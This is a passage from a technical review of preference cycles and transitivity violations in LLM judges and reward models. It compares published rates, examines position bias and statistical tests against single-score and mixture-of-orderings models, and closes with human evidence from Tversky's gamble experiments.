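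Xu and colleagues tested the influence of position bias directly. They called a prompt consistent if swapping the responses did not change the winner of any of the three pairs, and ambiguous otherwise. More than 96% of prompts were ambiguous for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent. When it judged the three models of similar ability, 217 of the 805 prompts were consistent, and these produced only one cycle, compared with 22 among the 588 ambiguous prompts. Violations also became steadily more common as the total difference between the two orders grew.

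From this, Xu and colleagues infer two causes, position bias and an inherent tendency of the judge to apply criteria that form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their evidence for the inherent tendency is the cycles that remain among consistent prompts, and one case in 217 is weak evidence. However, the test is somewhat biased against finding this tendency. A judge is most likely to give the same verdict after a swap when one response is clearly better, and even a judge with shifting criteria would form few cycles on such prompts.

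Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders reduced its transitivity violations by 17% to 44%, compared with picking one order at random. The reduction was smallest when it compared the three models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations rose slightly because averaging its opposite verdicts produced more ties.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found that GPT-4o violated transitivity at a rate of 4.7%, Llama-4-Scout at 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash at 15.3%. The judges compared answers to questions that need a detailed explanation, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each judge compared every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted. Position bias may inflate these high rates too.

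Jahan and colleagues write the three pairs as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). If the judges also saw them in that order, a preference for the first answer would push them towards cycles. A separate test of answer order supports the idea that this bias contributed to the violations. Swapping the two answers changed GPT-4o's agreement with human choices by half a percentage point, but lowered Llama's by 1.7 points and Gemini's by 2.0. The three models rank in the same order for violations.

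Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if B has beaten both A and C, because no verdict between A and C can then complete a cycle. Their description suggests that they excluded these triples when calculating their rates. Since these triples are all transitive, excluding them raises the rates. If B is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three, Gemini's 15.3% corresponds to between 6% and 11% of all triples, and GPT-4o's 4.7% to between 2% and 3%. The exact figures depend on whether they also excluded triples in which B lost to both A and C.

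### Written verdicts and underlying probabilities

Researchers can read a judge's preference from the verdict it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these two methods on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with responses from several models. The judge evaluated every pair of responses in both orders.

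Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when the responses are shown in one order and a 40% chance in the other. Combining its written verdicts gives a tie, because it picks A and then B. Averaging its probabilities gives A a 65% chance, so A wins. The table shows the share of triples in which Wang and colleagues found that each method broke transitivity, with and without a short written explanation before the verdict.

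| Judge | Written verdict, with explanation | Written verdict, without | Average probability, with explanation | Average probability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.4% | 21.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdicts cuts the violation rate by a factor of roughly four to nine. As in the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues count a violation when A beats B but both tie with C, and written verdicts produce many ties when position bias makes the results for the two orders disagree. Average probabilities almost never tie exactly, so the two right-hand columns are closer to the rate of true cycles. In those columns, the small Llama model's rate is still several times GPT-4o's, which supports the view that weaker judges form more cycles.

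Wang and colleagues also had the judges score each response separately from 1 to 9. Comparing average scores cannot produce a cycle. But a judge spreads its probability over several scores, and comparing responses by which is more likely to get the higher score can produce one. Suppose a judge gives response A a score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A outscores B with probability 5/9, B outscores C with probability 5/9, and C outscores A with probability 5/9. In practice, GPT-4o violated transitivity on at most 0.6% of triples with this method, and Llama on at most 0.1%.

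### Judges that reason before deciding

Written reasoning tends to raise the cycle rate, which matters for generative reward models because many of them reason before giving a verdict. Every rate in the table above is higher with an explanation than without. Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo as it judged the three models of similar ability. With no tie band, 23 of 805 prompts had a violation when the judge did not reason first, whether or not it had a checklist of questions to answer about the response. The number rose to 47 when the judge reasoned first, and to 52 when it also had the checklist.

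Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to response order. Across the pairs of models, the number of prompts on which swapping the responses left the winner unchanged rose from 473–496 to 560–577. Since cycles became more common as position bias weakened, position bias can't fully explain them.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out hidden criteria that differ from one comparison to the next. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a simpler possibility. They found that after writing an explanation, a judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict. On MT-Bench, the average spread of GPT-4o's verdicts on pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.114 without an explanation to 0.012 with one. A judge that slightly prefers A would report 55% without reasoning, but close to 100% for one response or the other after reasoning, depending on which arguments it happened to write.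 Averaging four of these near-certain reports gives a much noisier estimate than averaging four reports of 55%.

Letting the judge also declare ties raised the number of violations to 139 when it used reasoning and a checklist. Some of these violations probably involve ties rather than cycles.

The judges in these studies were prompted general-purpose language models, the newest of which date from late 2025. None of the studies measured cycles in a trained generative reward model. Such training might make cycles less common by making verdicts more accurate, or more common if the training data contain Condorcet cycles.

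### Rankings against a fixed baseline

Many leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline model. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of GPT-4-Turbo. If the preferences form a cycle, the choice of baseline determines which model ranks first. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A ranks first when B is the baseline, because A beats B and C loses to it. Likewise, B ranks first when C is the baseline, and C ranks first when A is the baseline.

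Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models, then ranked the models 20 times, each time with a different model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same position. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to intransitive verdicts by the judge.

But after averaging over prompts, they found no cycle among the 20 models. A cycle appeared only when they used a single call per pair with the responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. With the full procedure, the win rates departed only mildly from Bradley-Terry predictions. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude, and it won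 72%. These three win rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

Rankings can depend on the baseline even without a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. With C as the baseline, B ranks above A, although A usually beats B directly.

The order of two models can change with the baseline even when the judge ranks the responses to every prompt correctly. For example, if A writes better code than B, and B writes better letters than A, a baseline that writes better code than both and letters of a quality between theirs puts B ahead. A baseline that writes better letters than both and code of a quality between theirs puts A ahead. Some changes of position will also be due to chance, since a win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points and several of the models were nearly equal.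 These leaderboards are unstable, but their instability is poor evidence of how often judges form cycles.

The same problem affects training runs that compare every response with one reference, as in *Step 3.5 Flash*. The rewards cannot contain a cycle, but if the judge's preferences contain a cycle, the response that gets the highest reward depends on which reference the developer chose.

### The round-robin remedy

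Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other in a round-robin tournament and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. If the judge prefers one model with 70% probability, that model gets 0.7 wins and the other gets 0.3. This method removes the dependence on a baseline but does not remove cycles. A Bradley-Terry fit gives each model one score, which averages over its results against all opponents.

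To test the method, they compared the resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. They measured agreement with two rank correlations, for which 100% means identical rankings.

| Ranking method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
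| Round-robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the round-robin moved about five pairs into the right order without the length correction and four with it. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers moved 18 pairs into the right order under the fixed baseline, although that preference is a transitive bias and never produces a cycle. Some of the round-robin's advantage may come from having more data, since it uses 19 comparisons per model and prompt instead of one.

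In a full round-robin, a new model must play all the others. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matches with a method borrowed from Swiss-system chess tournaments. The new model first plays a random opponent to get a provisional score, then repeatedly plays whichever remaining model has the closest score. On a leaderboard of 100 models, a newcomer plays about seven opponents instead of 99, and the resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as those from the full round-robin.

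The choice of judge seems to matter far more than how the scores are computed. Gupta and Kumar ranked their eight summarisation systems on coherence by win rate, by Bradley-Terry, and by methods that search for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts. For each judge, changing the method changed agreement with human rankings by at most one pair of systems. Mistral, which had the highest triple cycle rate on coherence, had a Kendall correlation with human rankings of 7%, against 57% to 71% for the other three judges. Four judges are too few to show that cycles predict errors, but Mistral's ranking would have been poor under any of these methods.

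### Why the published rates are not comparable

The table separates triple cycle rates from the share of prompts or documents with at least one cycle.

| Measurement | Judges | Candidates per prompt | Ties and order | Share of triples | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three others | 4 | Ties ignored; order not described | not reported | 5–9% |
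| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini | 8 | No ties; no swapping described | 0.8–4.1% | 33–67% |
| Xu and colleagues, without tie band | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Both orders averaged | 0.2–2.9% | the same |
| Xu and colleagues, without tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Both orders averaged | 0.2–2.0% | the same |
| Xu and colleagues, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Some ties count as violations | 4.0–8.4% | the same |
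| Xu and colleagues, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Some ties count as violations | 20.9–22.9% | the same |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6 | Some ties count as violations; both orders | 0.3–2.6% | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | Some ties count as violations; both orders | 2.3–23.4% | not reported |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | 3 or more | Majority of three calls; some transitive triples apparently excluded | 4.7–15.3% | not reported |

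The share of prompts with at least one cycle grows with the number of candidates because each added candidate creates new triples, any of which can be cyclic. Three candidates form one triple, four form four triples, and eight form 56. Llama-3.1-70B's 67% on fluency and GPT-5.2's 5.0% therefore do not show that Llama-3.1-70B is thirteen times as inconsistent as GPT-5.2.

With four candidates per prompt, the share of prompts that contain a cycle gives an approximate range for the share of triples that are cyclic, because a set of four responses with no ties contains at most two cyclic triples out of four. If 5.0% of prompts contain a cycle, between 1.3% and 2.5% of triples are cyclic. If 8.2% of prompts do, the range is 2.1% to 4.1%. These rates are similar to those of the older judges that Gupta and Kumar tested on summaries, but judges may still have improved, because the tasks differ and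 closely matched responses produce more cycles.

Treating triples as independent overestimates how many larger sets contain a cycle, because cycles cluster. When Mistral judged coherence, 4.1% of triples were cycles. If the 56 triples for each document were independent, about 90% of documents would have at least one cycle, but Gupta and Kumar found one in only 50%. One reason is that triples share pairs. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one error creates six cycles, one with each summary in between. Some documents are also much harder to judge than others, and a judge can make many errors on those.

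## Tests of whether cycles are more than random error

Random error can account for many of the cycles in LLM verdicts, but not for all of the inconsistency in those verdicts. When researchers give a model the same comparisons many times, one score per item plus identically distributed random noise usually can't explain the resulting win rates. This mismatch can occur without a cycle, and it also appears on questions with a known answer, where any cycle must include a mistake.

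### What random error alone predicts

A judge that follows a true order A, B, C but reverses each verdict independently with probability e can form a cycle in two ways. If it reverses only the comparison of A with C, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which happens with probability e(1 − e)². If it reverses only the other two comparisons, the cycle runs the other way, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), the rate given in the first section, which is 16% when e is 0.2.

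Judges err more often on close pairs than on distant ones, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 94% of the time. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.06, and the reverse cycle has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.94. Each is about 3.8%, so the chance of a cycle in either direction is about 7.5%. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions are equally likely whatever the scores, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the sum of the log-odds around the loop, which is zero.

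If a judge compares the same three responses many times and its cycles mostly run in one direction, Bradley-Terry does not fully describe its verdicts, but the judge need not have a cyclic preference. A judge that follows a true order but errs on 10% of all pairs forms one cycle 8.1% of the time and the opposite one 0.9% of the time. Bradley-Terry does not fit this judge because it predicts fewer errors between the best and worst responses than between neighboring ones, whereas the judge errs equally often on every pair.

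Strong stochastic transitivity limits how often cycles can occur, even without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. If a judge's win rates satisfy it, its verdicts are independent, and it favors A over B and B over C, the chance of a cycle is at most x(1 − x), where x is the larger of those two win rates. That is never more than 25%, so if independent verdicts on a triple form a cycle in clearly more than a quarter of repeated trials, the judge's win rates violate strong transitivity. Weak transitivity allows many more cycles. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and the judge chooses A or C with equal probability, half of the trials produce a cycle.

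These tests need repeated comparisons, which also show whether a judge agrees with itself across runs. *Can LLMs Rank?* distinguishes this agreement from consistency within a single run. A judge that draws a new random ranking for each run never forms a cycle within a run, but it agrees with itself across runs only by chance. A judge that repeats the same cycle in every run agrees with itself perfectly. In the paper, three LLMs ranked homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen agreed best with itself across runs.

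The same study simulated Bradley-Terry judges, whose consistency rose as the number of cases grew, while the LLMs' consistency levelled off. This is weak evidence against the LLMs having a single noisy ranking, because Bradley-Terry also predicts that the share of triples that form cycles stays constant if new cases come from the same range of scores as the old ones.

### The case that cycles are mostly error

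Liu and colleagues assume that a true ranking exists and that each verdict independently matches it with the same probability p, which is above one half. Suppose the judge prefers the worst response to the best. Each response ranked between them then forms a cycle with them if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if another verdict in the cycle is wrong, so each third response completes one with probability at most p(1 − p). When p is 0.9, an error this serious is part of about nine times as many cycles as a correct verdict.

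This suggests cleaning the data by discarding the verdicts that contradict the best overall ordering. Liu and colleagues simulated judges comparing 8 to 12 responses, with p between 0.7 and 0.9. Errors made up 85% of the verdicts their algorithm discarded, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

Random error produced every cycle in the simulation, so the result shows that the filter works if cycles come mainly from random error. Liu and colleagues list this premise among their conditions. They also concede that responses with different strengths can produce genuine intransitivity, which the filter would wrongly remove.

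The paper's figures suggest that random error accounts for only a small share of judges' mistakes. With the most detailed prompt, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 85.7% and formed a cycle on 6.7% of prompts. If the other 14% of verdicts were all independent errors, about a third of prompts would contain a cycle. If ties explain more than half of the shortfall and only 6% of verdicts are wrong, independent errors would still produce cycles on about 15% of prompts. An independent error rate of just over 2% is enough to produce the measured cycle rate. Most of the judge's other mistakes must either fit some consistent order, as a preference for long answers does, or swap adjacent responses in the ranking, which never creates a cycle on its own.

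Gupta and Kumar compared ranking methods and found that the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, which overrules cycles, was on the whole no closer to the human ranking than a ranking by win rate. From this they conclude that the transitivity violations are "sparse noise rather than systematic directional bias".

The experiment can't support that conclusion. If cycles were random errors, removing them should, if anything, have helped. It should not have helped if they reflected real preferences. The test also had little chance of detecting a difference, because the ranking pools verdicts from 30 documents and a few cycles in each hardly affect the total.

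Elsewhere, Gupta and Kumar write of the same cycles that "this is not random noise", because a few documents contain most of them. The two statements are compatible if the judge guesses on hard documents and decides reliably on easy ones, so that its errors are random but unevenly spread. The data do rule out a single error rate for every pair. When judging coherence, Llama formed cycles on 0.8% of triples. With eight summaries per document, a uniform error rate that produced this figure would lead to cycles in about 16% of documents. Llama formed cycles in 33% of documents, and never more than two cyclic triples in any one document. This pattern is expected if errors fall mostly on summaries of nearly equal quality. Mistral's cycles, in contrast, were concentrated in one document.

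Gupta and Kumar argue that some documents are inherently hard. As evidence, they computed a range of plausible human ratings around each judge's numerical rating and found that different judges tend to have wide ranges on the same documents. But for a given judge and criterion, the width of the range depends only on the rating, because the scale cuts the range off at 1 and 5. Judges that give similar ratings will therefore have similar widths, whether or not the document is hard. Checking whether different judges form cycles on the same triples would be a more direct test.

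### A test against any single score

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to reject the single-score account in general, not just Bradley-Terry. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks were subjective, asking which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit (based on the Moral Machine experiment). The other two had factual answers, asking which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. For each task, each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt, both orders of presentation and randomly chosen labels.

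They measure the strong-transitivity deficit. They rank the items by average win rate and take every set of three, A, B and C, in that order. The deficit of a triple is how far A's win rate over C falls below the larger of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C, or zero if it does not fall below. If A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 62% of the time, the deficit is 11 percentage points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples.

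Sampling error alone makes this average positive, so the researchers need to know how large it would be if the verdicts were noisy readings of a single score. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes a class of models in which each item has a fixed quality plus a random noise term, and the item with the higher total wins. If the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for every item, the win rate depends only on the difference in quality and rises with it. This implies strong transitivity, whatever the noise distribution.

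Chawla and colleagues approximate this whole class without choosing a formula. They use an item's average win rate as a proxy for its quality and fit a curve that predicts a pair's win rate from the gap between the two averages. The curve can take any shape that never falls. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and count how many have a deficit as large as the observed one.

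The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. To check whether mixing prompts caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each prompt version and presentation order. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, and in most of them every simulated deficit was smaller than the observed one.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the excess over the simulated deficit, which ranges from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The approximation in the fitted curve, which works best when the items' qualities are close together, could easily produce an excess of 0.02 points but is much less likely to explain one of nine points.

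Fixing the presentation order leaves position bias in the data. Suppose a judge scores three items P, Q and R at 0, 2 and 1, always sees them in alphabetical order, and adds one point to whichever comes first. Under Bradley-Terry, Q beats R 88% of the time, R beats P 50% of the time, and Q beats P only 73% of the time. The deficit is 15 points, even though the judge's underlying score for each item never changes. Pooling both orders removes a uniform position bias, but the pooled data also mix four prompts. Averaging the two orders within each prompt would avoid both problems. Chawla and colleagues describe a matrix that averages the two orders, but their tabulated results come from the fixed-order conditions.

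### A deficit without a cycle

The deficit can appear without a cycle, so it does not measure cycles. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024), whose work Chawla and colleagues adapted for their simulations, take three scores spaced α apart and add a cyclic component of size β to each pair. Strong transitivity fails once β exceeds α/2, but a cycle appears only once β exceeds 2α, which is four times as large.

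Some of the inconsistencies in the Chawla data are cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the rejections do not show how many of the violations are cycles.

The null model also assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Suppose a model's population estimates are precise for cities A and B but very uncertain for city C. It might put A above B every time, B above C 60% of the time and A above C 69% of the time. The deficit is 31 points, yet the model has a single ranking and its majority verdicts contain no cycle. As long as the noise is symmetric, unequal uncertainty can never produce a majority cycle, however large the deficit. A rejection is therefore evidence only against a single score with identical noise, which is narrower than Chawla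 and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering can explain the data.

### Several orderings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's verdicts come from several consistent orderings, as majority verdicts do in a Condorcet cycle. In their statistical model, each comparison uses one of up to five sets of scores, drawn with fixed probabilities. The verdict is then a coin flip with some further probability, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry with those scores.

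They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings. Two equally common orderings count as two, and a rare ordering adds only a fraction. The first number in each table cell is this estimate, and the second is the median excess deficit, in percentage points, over the eight combinations of prompt and order. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
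|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 / 7.8 | 1.6* / 2.4 | 3.0 / 1.7 | 4.1 / 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 / 8.6 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 1.0 / 2.4 | 1.0 / 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 / 9.2 | 3.5* / 5.8 | 4.9 / 6.3 | 1.0 / 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* / 3.9 | 1.9 / 3.8 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 4.5 / 5.5 |
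| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 / 8.6 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 0.02 | 3.0* / not reported |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

The human estimate comes from votes in the Moral Machine experiment. The largest component, with 59% of comparisons, favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favors saving doctors, executives and people who obey the law. A third accounts for the remaining 15%. One would expect several orderings because the votes come from many people. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

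The presence of several orderings can't fully explain the deficits. In eight cells the fit finds a single ordering, which satisfies strong transitivity, but the verdicts in all eight have an excess deficit. The clearest case is OLMo on half-lives, with one ordering and an excess of 7.7 points. GPT-OSS has nearly four orderings on the moral dilemmas but an excess of only 2.6 points.

The estimates of the number of orderings are also uncertain. Three of them are close to the maximum of five, and in Chawla and colleagues' tests on simulated data, their model recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The estimates also use counts pooled over the four prompts, so some of the orderings may reflect different wordings of the question.

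Pairwise counts do not determine the orderings behind them. A judge that splits 50–50 on every pair among A, B and C may be alternating between the rankings ABC and CBA, or drawing at random from all six rankings. The fit can distinguish such explanations only because it assumes that each ordering follows Bradley-Terry.

The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts win rates for pairs it was not fitted on. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted each model on four and predicted the win rates in the fifth. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat single-ordering Bradley-Terry models, both with and without coin flips. The gains were largest on half-lives and the moral dilemmas and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Errors that were independent from pair to pair would not help predict a new pair, so the verdicts contain some structure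 that one set of scores misses.

This structure could still have a cause other than several orderings. A mixture that places an item near the top in one ordering and near the bottom in another behaves much like a single ordering with high uncertainty about that item. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their data to distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

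### Testing for mixtures directly

In any mixture of consistent orderings, the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 200%, so the three majorities in a Condorcet cycle cannot all exceed two-thirds. A cycle with three win rates of 60% passes this test, and one with three win rates of 70% fails. Researchers can apply the test without fitting any scores.

Testing whether win rates could come from a mixture of orderings is different from testing weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that if A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time, the win rates satisfy weak transitivity but cannot come from any mixture of orderings. They also give the opposite example, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Those win rates violate weak transitivity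 but can come from a mixture of orderings.

Researchers asked five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty, which make 21 pairs. Each model judged the pairs using six sets of short descriptions, in both orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of verdicts across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so their data contain no sampling error.

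Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity, meaning that they fitted a single ordering. If verdicts were coin flips, only 0.24% of sets would do so. The other 24 contained cycles in the models' probabilities, so repeated sampling would not remove them. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of orderings, which is evidence against Chawla and colleagues' explanation.

That figure probably overstates the failure, because the test does not tolerate small departures. A model that prefers A to B and B to C 99% of the time, and A to C 95% of the time, fails because its rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 203%, above the limit of 200%. GPT-5.2 fitted a single ordering on 10 of its 12 sets, and on six of them it followed that ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair. It fitted a mixture on only five sets.

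Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of the 30 cases Wasson and colleagues tested. When they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models were consistent with both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings. For three of these four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this consistency an artifact of aggregation, but averaging over the two orders also cancels position bias, so part of it may be real.

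An earlier study from the same group found almost no violations. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between gambles. They tested weak transitivity and a mixture model of transitivity, comparing each with an unconstrained alternative using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. In 300 tests of each kind, they found substantial evidence against weak transitivity once and against the mixture model ten times. However, they pooled choices from both presentation orders, so a language model that always chose the first gamble would score 50% on every pair and pass both tests.

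A test may also find no violation because it has too little data. For this reason, Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, makes the failure of weak transitivity the null hypothesis, so the data must show that every triple is far enough from a cycle to reject it. If the observed win rates among three responses are all 60% in favour of the better one, the test needs about 105 comparisons of each pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. At 55%, it needs about 420. Gupta and Kumar asked their judges about each pair three times, which is enough to count cycles but not to establish whether a judge's underlying preference on a close triple is cyclic.

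### Mistakes that repeat

On the two factual tasks, a cycle must include at least one false verdict, so it cannot be a legitimate preference. For example, a model might rank Denver above Boston, Boston above Detroit and Detroit above Denver by population. The strong-transitivity test also rejects the hypothesis that a single score explains the choices on these tasks. The median excess deficit is 3.6 points on half-lives and 2.4 on jokes, so a larger deficit is not evidence that values are involved.

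The mixture model also finds several orderings of the cities. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the components, with a combined weight of 41%, place Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest component places it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and reserve the term value pluralism for the jokes and moral dilemmas. They base this distinction on the subject of the question, since the statistics look the same in both cases.

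Other studies find errors of this kind on questions that have a correct order. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two entities ranks higher on a numerical attribute, and separately asked for each entity's value. Comparing those values gave the right answer considerably more often than asking directly. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), many models contradicted themselves about which of two places lies further east because they mishandled negative longitudes. A model that reads the minus sign correctly in some comparisons and ignores it in others can produce the same cycle every time.

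Repeating the comparisons can separate random cycles from stable ones, but a stable cycle may still reflect a consistent error. For comparisons of city populations, census data show whether the model is wrong. For jokes and moral dilemmas, the only comparable check is whether people's own preferences form the same cycles.

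## Evidence on cycles in human choices

People's choices form cycles, but usually at rates that ordinary inconsistency could produce. The evidence for lasting cyclic preferences comes mainly from gambles that researchers designed to provoke them. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether people have such preferences, although papers on reward models that can represent cycles often treat them as an established finding of psychology. The psychologists' experiments used gambles, college applicants and candy bars, not text written by language models.

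### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce reliable cycles in the laboratory, which earlier preference experiments had failed to do. He was not testing whether human preferences are transitive in general.

Tversky designed the experiments around a decision rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it chooses by the most important attribute unless the difference seems too small to matter, in which case they choose by another attribute. The tenant in the first section, who ignored small differences in rent, followed this rule. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but ignores IQ gaps of three points or less because the scores are imprecise. The employer chooses between close candidates by experience instead, but several ignored gaps can add up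 to more than three points and produce a cycle.

Tversky built five gambles to trigger this rule.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. Tversky expected some people to take the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, and the better odds when choosing between gambles a and e.

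Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already chose in roughly this way. Each then made every comparison 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their answers. Six participants' majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was significant for five of them by his test. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

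In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and gave them applicants spaced to match their own thresholds. Their majority choices formed cycles on 31% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The instructions may have encouraged students to use the rule, because they described intellectual ability as the most important factor and warned that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. None of the students noticed that their choices were intransitive. One attributed the intransitivity to a mistake, but called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

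The cycles depended on how Tversky spaced the options. Of 36 other students who saw three versions of the gambles, 13 showed the intransitive pattern with the original set, six with wider gaps in probability, and eight with narrower gaps in prize. A language model's responses to a prompt are not deliberately spaced in this way.

Tversky also proved a result that does not assume people ignore anything. Suppose a person compares two options attribute by attribute, assigns each difference a weight, and adds up the weights. With three or more attributes, this person's preferences are transitive only if the weight is proportional to the size of the difference on every attribute. Otherwise, some possible options form a cycle, though the person may never encounter them.

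Tversky (1969) thought that people would be more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when the options are presented that way, as when political candidates take turns speaking on each issue. Seeing one whole option at a time encourages people to evaluate each option overall, which cannot produce a cycle. An annotator who reads two complete responses in turn is closer to evaluating each one overall, while an annotator who works through a checklist for both is closer to comparing them attribute by attribute.

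### Sampling error and changing preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's data do not show intransitive preferences. A person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still produce a cycle over time. In their example, an advisor always meets her student at whichever place is nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, with each teaching day's ranking counted as one vote.

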